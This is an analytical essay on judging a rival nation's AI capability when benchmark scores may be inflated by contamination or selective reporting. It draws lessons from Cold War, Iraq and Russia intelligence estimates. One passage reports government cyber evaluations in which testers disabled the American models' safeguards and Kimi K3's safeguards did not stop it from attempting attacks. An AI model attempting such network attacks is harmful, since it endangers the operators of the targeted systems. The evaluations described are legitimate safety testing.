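# Estimating a Rival Nation's AI Capability When Benchmark Scores May Be Gamed

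## What is being estimated, and why a reported score is weak evidence

Estimating a rival nation's AI capability means judging from outside how good another country's AI systems are, how many of them it can run, and what it can do with them. Governments need such estimates to set research budgets, military plans and export controls on chips. Estimates can differ widely. In spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek's new language model, V4 Pro, was about two months behind the best American models by DeepSeek's own figures and about eight months behind by those of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models. Much of the public evidence comes from companies that win customers and investors by looking strong.

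The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's numbers. DeepSeek's published scores put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old at the time. CAISI's own tests put it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), however, DeepSeek wrote that the model trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months on reasoning. (The frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given date, and the public frontier is the most capable models that companies have released.) Neither party need have lied for their results to differ. CAISI re-ran one of the tests in DeepSeek's report and got the same result, and the two disagreed mostly because they ran different tests.

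### From tasks to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix faults in real software. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Someone must first decide how to word the question, how long the model may reason, which tools it may use and how to grade the answer. Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools and computing budget that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance.

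Elicitation can greatly change the same model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro got 7.7 percent right without extended reasoning, 34.5 percent with a high reasoning budget and 37.7 percent with the maximum. With web search and a programming tool, it got 48.2 percent. On a university-run mathematics competition from February 2026, its score rose from 31.7 to 95.2 percent. For the maximum setting, DeepSeek also replaced its usual mathematics prompt with one that demanded a rigorous proof. For programming tasks, it used its own software, which gave the model a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps.

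Two honest testers can get different numbers from the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek lists V4 Pro at 80.6 percent and Opus 4.6 at 80.8, while CAISI got 74 for V4 Pro and 79 for Opus 4.6. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its prompts, supporting software and budgets differ. Neither pair is the "true" one. Generous elicitation is better for estimating what a rival's model can do at its best, while equal conditions allow a fairer comparison, even if both models then do worse than they could.

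Even under perfect conditions, a score would not be a capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they measure height. A score is only an indicator of it. To trust that indicator, we want tests of the same ability to agree with each other (convergent validity), and to agree with each other more than they agree with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' ranks on one mathematics test follow their ranks on a geography trivia test as closely as they follow their ranks on a second mathematics test, we have little reason to think that either mathematics test measures mathematics in particular.

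That seems to be roughly the situation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings correlated as strongly between benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", as between benchmarks with the same label. In some cases, a shared answer format or task structure predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Benchmark makers have often not tried to rule this out. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either used a contested definition of what they measured or did not define it.

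Benchmarks are more useful for comparing countries than *The Benchmark Trap* suggests when it concludes that many are largely useless. If rankings on very different tests agree, the tests are probably measuring something general, and an estimator usually wants a general comparison first. Such agreement is a bigger problem for narrow claims, such as that a rival has caught up "in reasoning" while lagging "in knowledge". It also offers no protection against a developer who has worked on the tests rather than on the ability they are meant to measure.

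Gaming is anything, deliberate or not, that raises a benchmark score without raising the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The best-known form is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Developers train on text from across the internet, where benchmark questions circulate freely, so contamination can happen through carelessness. A developer can also train on thousands of problems that closely resemble the test, or report only the benchmarks on which its model does well. Selective reporting makes the model look more capable overall than it is, though it doesn't raise any individual score.

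The standard defense is a held-out test, whose tasks are unpublished so that developers cannot have trained on them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. V4 Pro is open-weight, so CAISI could run it on computers it controlled and keep its questions private. A closed-weight model is available only through its developer's service, so a tester has to send the questions to the developer's machines and trust the developer not to keep them. Whether a test is held-out is therefore a matter of degree. One of the two held-out tests that CAISI used, part of the abstract-reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, is called "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

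### What a country can be behind in

News reports from 2026 make the AI gap between China and the United States appear to swing wildly. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based that claim partly on the model's first place in web-page coding at Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

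These figures measure different things. A percentage does not measure time, and it depends heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent on one mathematics contest but trailed it by 34 points on PortBench, a private programming test. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, the gap between them on that test must be small, even if they differ widely elsewhere.

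Nearly all published estimates of how far one country's AI is behind another's compare the best released models, because those are the ones outsiders can test. These estimates are a reasonable guide to what businesses and the public can use, but a worse guide to the best models that exist, since developers use their models internally before (and sometimes instead of) releasing them. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. Six weeks is a large error if the estimated gap is two months. Developers in both countries can hold models back, so the gap between internal models could be wider or narrower than the gap between released ones.

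A country also needs computers to run its models on. One copy of a model can answer a benchmark's questions, but using it across an economy or an intelligence service may take millions of copies running at once. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in a single year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that country is more capable in the ways that matter to a finance ministry or a general staff. Open weights widen the gap between the quality of a country's models and its overall capability, because a country can download a rival's model but not its chips.

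Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence of military use, which depends on whether armed forces have put a model into service, connected it to their own data and weapons, and trained people to rely on it. A country with a slightly worse model could easily be ahead in all of that. The nearest public measurements concern cyberattack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did on about 20. A week earlier, Kimi K3 had topped Arena's web-coding ranking.

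Even those results measure a model's capability rather than an armed service's. The simulated network had no defenders, and models faced no consequences for setting off alarms. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal choosing among publicly available models, the practical gap between the American models and Kimi K3 was presumably smaller than the tests showed.

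### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

An estimator who has decided to compare the best released models and express the gap in months can still measure it in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader's best model was as good as the follower's best model is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best model.

A made-up timeline shows the difference. The numbers are points on some scale of ability that has no upper limit.

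| Month | Leader's best model | Follower's best model |
|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | 44 |
| June | 70 | 50 |
| April of the next year | (unknown) | 70, if it keeps gaining 2 points a month |

In June the follower reaches 50, where the leader was in March, so the backward-looking lag is three months. But the leader also jumps to 70 in June. At 2 points a month, the follower needs ten months to cover those 20 points, so the forward-looking lag is ten months, and a newspaper could correctly report either figure in June.

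If both countries progress along straight lines the relation is simple. Let *D* be the difference in ability today, *r*<sub>L</sub> the leader's rate of improvement and *r*<sub>F</sub> the follower's. Then

backward-looking lag = *D* / *r*<sub>L</sub>, and forward-looking lag = *D* / *r*<sub>F</sub>.

The forward-looking and backward-looking lags are equal when both countries improve at the same speed. If the leader improves twice as fast as the follower, the forward-looking lag is twice the backward-looking one. If the follower improves faster than the leader, the forward-looking lag is shorter, and a long backward-looking lag makes the follower's position look worse than it is.

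For example, the analyst scaling01 placed Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI fits across many benchmarks. Kimi K3 fell between two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. On the same scale, the trend in Chinese models pointed to a match for Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch, with a range from under 9 months to over 14. The analyst had to infer Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index. The 11 months are counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April. Counted from mid-July, when Kimi K3 appeared, the same trend line put the match a little under eight months away.

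The backward-looking lag is easier to defend, since both models exist and have dates. The forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and AI's contribution to AI research. But it is closer to what a government wants to know when it asks how long a lead will last.

### Signals and indices

Scholars of international politics worked on a similar problem long before anyone benchmarked a language model. States have reasons to look stronger or more determined than they are, and other states have to decide what to believe. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence into signals and indices. Signals are statements or actions that get their meaning from a "tacit or explicit understanding among the actors", as a diplomatic warning does. Indices carry "some inherent evidence that the image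 projected is correct", because observers believe they are inseparable from what the actor can or intends to do. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote both definitions in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

A weak state can issue a threat as easily as a strong one, but an index, as Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, is either too hard to fake or too integral to what the actor is. Yarhi-Milo, writing about how states read each other's intentions, explains that an action any type of actor can easily take gives an observer no credible information about which type is acting. For capabilities, a good index is a sign so closely tied to the real capability that a rival cannot easily produce it without having that capability.

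One can put this in terms of probability. Evidence *E* should shift the odds that a rival is level with the leader, as against well behind, by the ratio of two likelihoods:

odds after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* if level) / P(*E* if behind).

A developer's chart showing parity with the leader is only weak evidence of parity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose parity is as likely as not, and the developer would publish such a chart 95 percent of the time if its model were level with the leader and 80 percent of the time if it were six months behind. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the chart raises the probability of parity from 50 to 54 percent. Now suppose the model would match the leader on a good held-out test 90 percent of the time if it were level and 15 percent of the time if it were behind. The ratio is then 6, so a match raises the probability from 50 to 86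 percent.

Evidence about AI falls along a scale between the two kinds.

| Evidence | What a weaker developer would have to do to produce it | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chart | Choose favorable benchmarks and settings | In either direction, but usually upward |
| A public leaderboard | Tune the model to a known format or to voters' tastes | It may reward one popular skill |
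| A held-out test | Have the ability, or get hold of the tasks | Few tasks; poor elicitation can hide real ability |
| Chip counts | Buy or make the chips | Hidden chips; large differences in how well developers use them |

Chip counts are an index that is hard to inflate, but they bear directly on how many models a country can run and only loosely on how good its best model is. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the computing power for training. In Jervis's wording, observers *believe* that an index is inseparable from the capability, and they can be wrong. Snyder credits him with also studying how actors manipulate indices. When a held-out test's questions have leaked, the test has turned from an index into a signal without the observers noticing.

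Jervis's theory fits AI poorly in one respect. He wrote about states that address other states, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may diverge from those of their home governments. DeepSeek's charts are presumably advertising for programmers choosing a model, so an inflated score is not necessarily part of a national deception campaign. The commercial motive also means that a company's admissions deserve more weight than its boasts. DeepSeek had little to gain from writing that it was three to six months behind, so that sentence is better evidence than the charts around it.

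### The two errors

Overestimating a rival leads to unnecessary spending and racing. Jervis's work on the security dilemma, as Snyder describes it, explains how the mistake reinforces itself. When one state arms out of insecurity, it makes others less secure, and they arm in turn, even if all of them would have preferred to keep things as they were. In AI, overestimating a rival can also put safety testing at risk. American developers test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese developers do, according to scaling01, who thinks this could make the real gap a month longer than the measured one. A government that believes its lead is two months will come under pressure to give up a month of extra testing that it would readily accept if it believed its lead was eight months.

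Underestimating a rival leaves a country open to surprise, and sometimes to worse. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey's observation that excessive military optimism often accompanies the outbreak of war, and recalls how few people expected Germany's blitzkrieg to defeat France in 1940. According to Axios, estimates that China was six to twelve months behind had reassured American officials before Kimi K3. If network defenders plan on having that long before a foreign model matches today's best American one, and the true figure is two months, they will be repairing their systems after the attacks have begun.

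An analyst who relies on a single number can overrate or underrate a rival. Someone who took DeepSeek's charts at face value in April 2026 would have overrated China's best released model. Someone who treated CAISI's eight-month figure as a measure of China's overall AI capability might have underrated an unreleased Chinese model, or a military that was making better use of an older one. Jervis remarks that only war can establish the true state of a military balance, but AI analysts can test at least the released models in peacetime.

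## When rivals were overestimated: bombers, missiles, Iraq and Russia

In the 1950s American analysts could test almost nothing that the Soviet Union built. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had hardly any agents there with access to military secrets. So analysts counted what the Soviet government displayed or could not hide, and estimated the rest. They badly overestimated the Soviet bomber force and, within a few years, the missile force. Analysts with much better tools made related mistakes about Iraq in 2002 and Russia in 2022.

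### The bomber gap

The bomber scare began in April 1955, when Western observers at rehearsals for Moscow's May Day parade saw as many as ten Bisons, the Soviet Union's new four-engine jet bombers, flying in formation. Nobody has seriously disputed the sighting. The previous year's parade had featured only one Bison. According to the National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a note for the president's National Security Council, the US Air Force reasoned that if ten could fly at once, at least 17 had to exist, so series production must have started in August 1954, about a year earlier than analysts had thought. Assuming output would rise to 13 planes a month, the Air Force projected 247 Bisons by the end of 1957. The old estimate had been 50 in service by the middle of that year.

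The more famous sighting came on July 13, 1955, at the Aviation Day flypast over Tushino airfield. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a chapter on the episode by the journalist Fred Kaplan. In his account, American air attachés (officers posted to the embassy) counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. The Air Force again assumed that about twice as many planes existed as had flown, or more than 50.

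Analysts also estimated bomber production from the capacity of the factory. They took the floor space of the Bison plant in Moscow from German aerial photographs made during the Second World War, and calculated how many planes an efficient manager could build there. They applied a "learning curve", which American aircraft companies used to predict how output grows with experience. They also assumed that the plant ran two shifts and that the Soviet Union would soon open a second plant. Nobody had seen the second shift or the second plant, yet these two assumptions alone could roughly quadruple the estimate. The result, about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, matched the number that American targeting studies implied the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States. Analysts took the match as confirmation, although the supposed need was also a guess about Soviet aims.

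These calculations shaped the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal judgments agreed among the US intelligence agencies. NIE 11-56 of March 1956, reprinted in CIA's official history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 of the slower, propeller-driven Bears. It forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The agencies admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They raised their forecast in January 1957, when CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* predicted 500 Bisons and 300 Bears, or 800 heavy bombers, by mid-1960.

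The head of Army intelligence dissented in a footnote because the Soviet Union would have to build more than ten Bisons a month to go from 40 to 500 by mid-1960, while the evidence pointed to a steady two or three. At three a month, the force would have reached about 175. The Army therefore proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons, and even the low end was too high. According to the CIA history, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, apparently never considered the plane satisfactory, and kept about 100 Bears in service.

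Many retellings blame the error on a trick in which the Soviets supposedly flew ten Bisons past the reviewing stand, then circled back out of sight and flew them past again. The story is poorly documented. The CIA history says that observers later attributed the error to a deception, and that the planes "appear to have been" the same ten, giving the impression of at least 20. Kaplan gives the count as 28 and notes that some analysts speculated years later that planes had circled twice, but that nobody ever confirmed it. Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the same ten Bears and Bisons passed six times. Neither Kaplan nor the CIA history names a Soviet witness or document.

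The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union had tricked American intelligence into overestimating its existing bomber force, because the Soviets had passed up easy ways to push the number higher, such as withholding some of the newest evidence that had led analysts to cut their figures. But the study gave 22 as the number of Bisons whose existence was beyond doubt, because competent observers had seen that many in the air together in April 1956. This fits the circling story, since the CIA would presumably have used 28 if it had believed that 28 different Bisons flew over Tushino nine months earlier.

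The planes may well have circled, but the overestimate did not depend on it. The Air Force had projected 247 Bisons from the ten it saw in April, before the Tushino flypast. The CIA study's drafters came close to this conclusion when they conceded that the forecast for 1960 rested more on their general picture of Soviet aims than on direct evidence, and that they could not rule out self-deception. Verrier's *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* traces American overestimates of Soviet air strength to the early 1940s, long before the flypast.

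Between June 20 and July 10, 1956, U-2 spy planes made eight flights over communist territory, five of them over the Soviet Union. These flights are usually credited with ending the bomber gap. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. According to the Cold War Museum, the photographs showed no Bisons at any of the nine bomber bases that the planes flew over, though this did not prove that the Soviets had stopped building them. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the country the flights covered. NIE 11-56 put the number of Soviet long-range bomber bases at about 25. If all the Bisons had been at four of those bases, flights over nine bases picked at random would have missed every Bison about one time in seven.

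The photographs corrected the count of existing bombers much more than they corrected the forecast. The prediction of 800 dates from January 1957, six months after the flights. Numbers painted on the planes undermined the forecast. Edward Proctor ran an economic section at the CIA whose analysts knew how Soviet factories numbered their goods. In attachés' photographs, they found Bisons with tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the date of manufacture. About as much time had passed between the planes numbered 22 and 24 as between those numbered 24 and 31, which left no time to build six planes in between. The plant was therefore building Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force's estimate had assumed batches of ten.

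The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the floor space, the flypast and the general understanding of Soviet intentions. The objection to the sample size was fair, but the tail numbers came from actual production, while the Air Force's other arguments were mostly about what the Soviets could or should be doing. The argument was still unresolved in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Kaplan argues that the agencies gave up the big bomber forecasts only because they could now expect the same threat to arrive by missile. The CIA history gives more credit to improving analysis, which had brought the forecasts close to reality by 1958. Both can be true, but what happened next suggests Kaplan is right that the underlying assumptions had changed little.

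### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union carried out and announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In November an NIE concluded that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. Kaplan could find no solid evidence for the figure. He writes that Air Force analysts had expected the Soviets to have 500 bombers by about then, and that they in effect kept the number and replaced the bombers with ICBMs.

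Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, according to a formerly secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. Nobody had found a launch site outside the test range when the agencies approved the next major estimate in February 1960. The estimate gave a range for the number of missiles ready to fire, from what one factory could produce to what two could.

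The table shows how estimates of the number of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 changed as that date approached. The figures come from Parkinson and Potter and from the Birds' introductory essay.

| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or majority view | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Low end of 140–200 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | About 50 | Between the other two | About 200 |
| June 1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 |
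| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | Dissented |

The true number of launchers in mid-1961, which analysts reconstructed later in the decade, was four. The first forecast in the table was 35 to 50 times too high, and the September estimate, which people usually describe as the moment the truth came out, was still at least twice too high. For mid-1963, the February 1960 forecast was 350 to 450 against a true figure of 91, which was only four or five times too high. The Soviet Union did eventually build a large missile force, and the analysts' worst mistake was about how soon it would do so.

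Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, the agencies wrongly assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 was good for launching satellites but a poor weapon, because its supercooled fuel could not stay in its tanks for long and it needed enormous support facilities. The Soviet leadership decided to deploy only a handful and wait for the SS-7, a smaller missile that used storable fuel. Preparations for the newer missiles then looked from outside like the expected SS-6 deployment.

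People also confused estimates of what the Soviets could build with estimates of what they probably would build. In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they were able to build. Senators suspected that someone had changed the method to make the gap disappear, which CIA director Allen Dulles denied throughout a hostile hearing. An estimate of what a rival will probably build is more useful, but it requires evidence about the rival's decisions, and the CIA had very little in 1960.

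American intelligence had seen less activity than a large Soviet missile program should have produced. A panel of missile experts had expected 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but there had been only 25 by late August. Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and concluded that a Soviet force of 500 would require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Nobody had seen anything on that scale. A working group reviewed some 95 suspected launch sites, many of them from a closely held Air Force list. It confirmed only the test range, and rated four of the others "possible" and none "probable".

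For the Air Force, this only showed that American intelligence was missing the evidence. The argument was not absurd in 1960, since the U-2 had never photographed large parts of the country. In May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. The August estimate came out with 36 dissenting footnotes. (The Air Force also stood to get more money if the Soviet threat was large.)

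Satellites settled the question because they could cover the places where missiles might be. In August 1960 the first fully successful CORONA satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were blurry, and the first ones alone proved little about missiles. As coverage grew, analysts checked the suspected sites one at a time and found that each was either unrelated to ICBMs or in the early stages of construction. In June 1961 the agencies still could not say whether they had seen so few missile sites because their coverage was poor or because few existed. As satellites photographed more territory, poor coverage became a less likely explanation.

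Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, also told his British and American contacts in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev was trying to give the impression of a huge force that hardly existed. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone would not have been enough. On September 21 a new estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the coming months. According to the Birds, the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably had been since 1959. Khrushchev's bluff had helped persuade Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs.

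Estimating the capability of China's AI models by starting from the number of chips its factories could theoretically make would repeat the earlier method of estimating missile numbers from factory floor space.

### Iraq in 2002

By 2002 American satellites could photograph any building in Iraq, but analysts struggled to learn what went on inside. That October a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, and that it had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

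The main physical evidence for an Iraqi nuclear program was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. Officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan in 2001. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, because of the strength of the alloy, the tight manufacturing tolerances and the secrecy of the purchase. The US Department of Energy, whose staff included the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed. The tubes' walls were too thick to suit a centrifuge, but their dimensions matched those of the 81-millimeter artillery rockets that Iraq already made. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was probably reviving its nuclear program.

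The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories came mostly from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The official US inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that his debriefings had produced nearly 100 intelligence reports. A reader could easily forget that they all came from one source. German intelligence would not let American officers question him. In 2011 he publicly admitted that he had made the story up.

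Satellite images contradicted part of Curveball's story. He had described trucks going in and out of a particular building, but the images showed a wall where the trucks would have had to pass. According to the Silberman–Robb inquiry, analysts speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to deceive them. Analysts who reason this way can dismiss almost any satellite image that contradicts a source.

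The same inquiry found a subtler error in the chemical weapons estimate. Analysts saw increasing suspicious truck traffic at Iraqi depots and took it as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical munitions. But the United States had also begun photographing those depots more often, so some of the apparent increase may have come from the additional photographs.

Iraq's past made it seem reasonable to assume the worst. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden weapons programs from inspectors, and Western agencies had underestimated its nuclear work before 1991. Analysts who expected concealment then treated the lack of evidence as a sign that the concealment was good. Under the odds formula in the previous section, finding nothing should leave the odds that weapons exist roughly unchanged, because it is about equally likely whether weapons are well hidden or don't exist. It should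 lower the odds if people have searched hard in the right places, and it cannot reasonably raise them. An analyst who takes a foreign AI company's silence as proof that it has a stronger secret model makes the same mistake.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding stocks of banned weapons. On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that most of the estimate's key judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry found the same year that the government's public case had relied more heavily on the intelligence than was justified. Better evidence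 eventually changed the estimate in the two Soviet cases, but in Iraq governments went to war even though it had arrived before the invasion.

### Russia before February 2022

American intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but was much less accurate about what would happen next. According to press reports, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told members of Congress in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale attack. Russian forces never took the city, and by early April they had withdrawn from the area around it.

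In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien reviewed what prominent Western specialists on the Russian military had published before the invasion. They found that most had greatly overrated Russia and underrated Ukraine. The specialists had paid a lot of attention to new equipment, written doctrine and reorganized units, all of which an outsider can list. Some of the figures came from the Russian government. In December 2021, for instance, the defense ministry said that about 70 percent of the armed forces' equipment was modern.

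Exercises were the other main indicator. Russia held a large one every year, and for Zapad-2021, in September 2021, it announced some 200,000 participants, a figure many outside observers doubted. An exercise shows that an army can move troops and equipment on a schedule. But the organizers choose the terrain, the date and the enemy's behavior, and the supply trucks don't come under fire. An exercise is also a poor test of whether junior officers can improvise, units are fully manned, or someone has sold the fuel. The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested all of these within days. Columns stalled on the roads north of Kyiv, and many units turned out to be badly short of infantry.

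Cohen and O'Brien argue that the field as a whole failed, but some of its members have objected that they had pointed out these weaknesses. At least one warning was specific. In November 2021 Alex Vershinin, an American army officer, argued in *Feeding the Bear* that the Russian army had too few trucks to supply a large offensive more than about 90 miles from its depots. This information seems to have had little influence on the main judgment, that Russia would win quickly. Governments acted on that judgment, and several were reluctant to send Ukraine heavy weapons that they expected Russia to capture.

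A better objection is that the first weeks of the war were not a fair measure of Russian capability either. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues (2022), in a report for the Royal United Services Institute, describe a Russian plan to take control of Ukraine in about ten days. Planners kept it so secret that many units had no time to prepare for serious fighting, and a bad plan can make a competent army look incompetent. Russia adapted later, and in 2023 its defensive lines held against a Ukrainian offensive that many Western commentators had expected to achieve more. Estimates of the Russian army's strength could therefore have been too high in February 2022 and too low in March.

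Published lists of a country's AI laboratories, data centers and patents are like the equipment tables in this case. They show what a country has, but little about how well people use it.

### From the part that showed to the whole

Analysts in these cases mostly observed accurately, but they went wrong when they inferred capabilities they couldn't see from things they could see and count. Ten Bisons flew over Moscow in April 1955, the Soviet missile reached Kamchatka, Iraq ordered the tubes, and Russia owned the tanks. The exception was Curveball, whose claims were false, although the reports accurately recorded what he said.

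That step was so unreliable partly because the visible part was not a random sample. A government decides which planes to fly over a parade and which units to send on an exercise, and it picks good ones. Deliberate deception makes this bias worse but isn't needed to create it. Nobody staged the aluminum tubes for Western analysts, yet the tubes misled them more than the Tushino flypast did. Analysts noticed the tubes because they could be part of a bomb program, and overlooked thousands of purchases that fitted an ordinary army.

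Extrapolation then enlarged any error in the sample. To get from ten Bisons to 247, the Air Force had to assume how many planes were on the ground, when production had started and how fast it would grow. If three such assumptions are multiplied together and each is 50 percent too high, the estimate is more than three times the true value. These errors are rarely independent, because an analyst who believes that a rival is advancing quickly will tend to choose the higher value each time.

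The evidence that corrected the estimates was often duller than the evidence that produced them. Tail numbers, truck counts and photographs of empty forest don't frighten anyone, and no government would put them on display. They were useful because they came from the whole production run, supply system or territory, and because they would have looked different if the estimate had been right.

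## When rivals were underestimated: the Soviet bomb, the Zero and the 1960s missile build-up

American intelligence overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, but at the start of the Cold War it had underestimated the Soviet nuclear program, expecting the first atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. Western analysts also underrated Japan's best fighter plane before 1941, the Soviet missile force of the late 1960s and Iraq's nuclear program before 1991.

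### The Soviet atomic bomb

In their first forecast, in October 1946, CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their later forecasts became more precise but less accurate, as Steury (2005) points out in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum for President Truman, gave mid-1950 as "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

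The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949. According to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents, analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb on September 20, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. The CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. That is roughly true only if the error is measured from the earliest date analysts thought possible, rather than the one they thought most probable.

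Analysts could see very little of the Soviet bomb program, so they relied on estimates of its uranium supply, which they thought they could measure. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium. Analysts concluded from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union had too little usable ore for a fast program.

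They also had evidence to the contrary. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of calcium going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German team was producing uranium for the Soviets.

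In a June 1947 report, the analysts worked out that the calcium implied two large reactors for making plutonium. But a project of that size would need more uranium than they believed the Soviets had, so they concluded that the program was going badly and had at most a small pilot reactor. They had two conflicting estimates of the uranium supply and trusted the older one.

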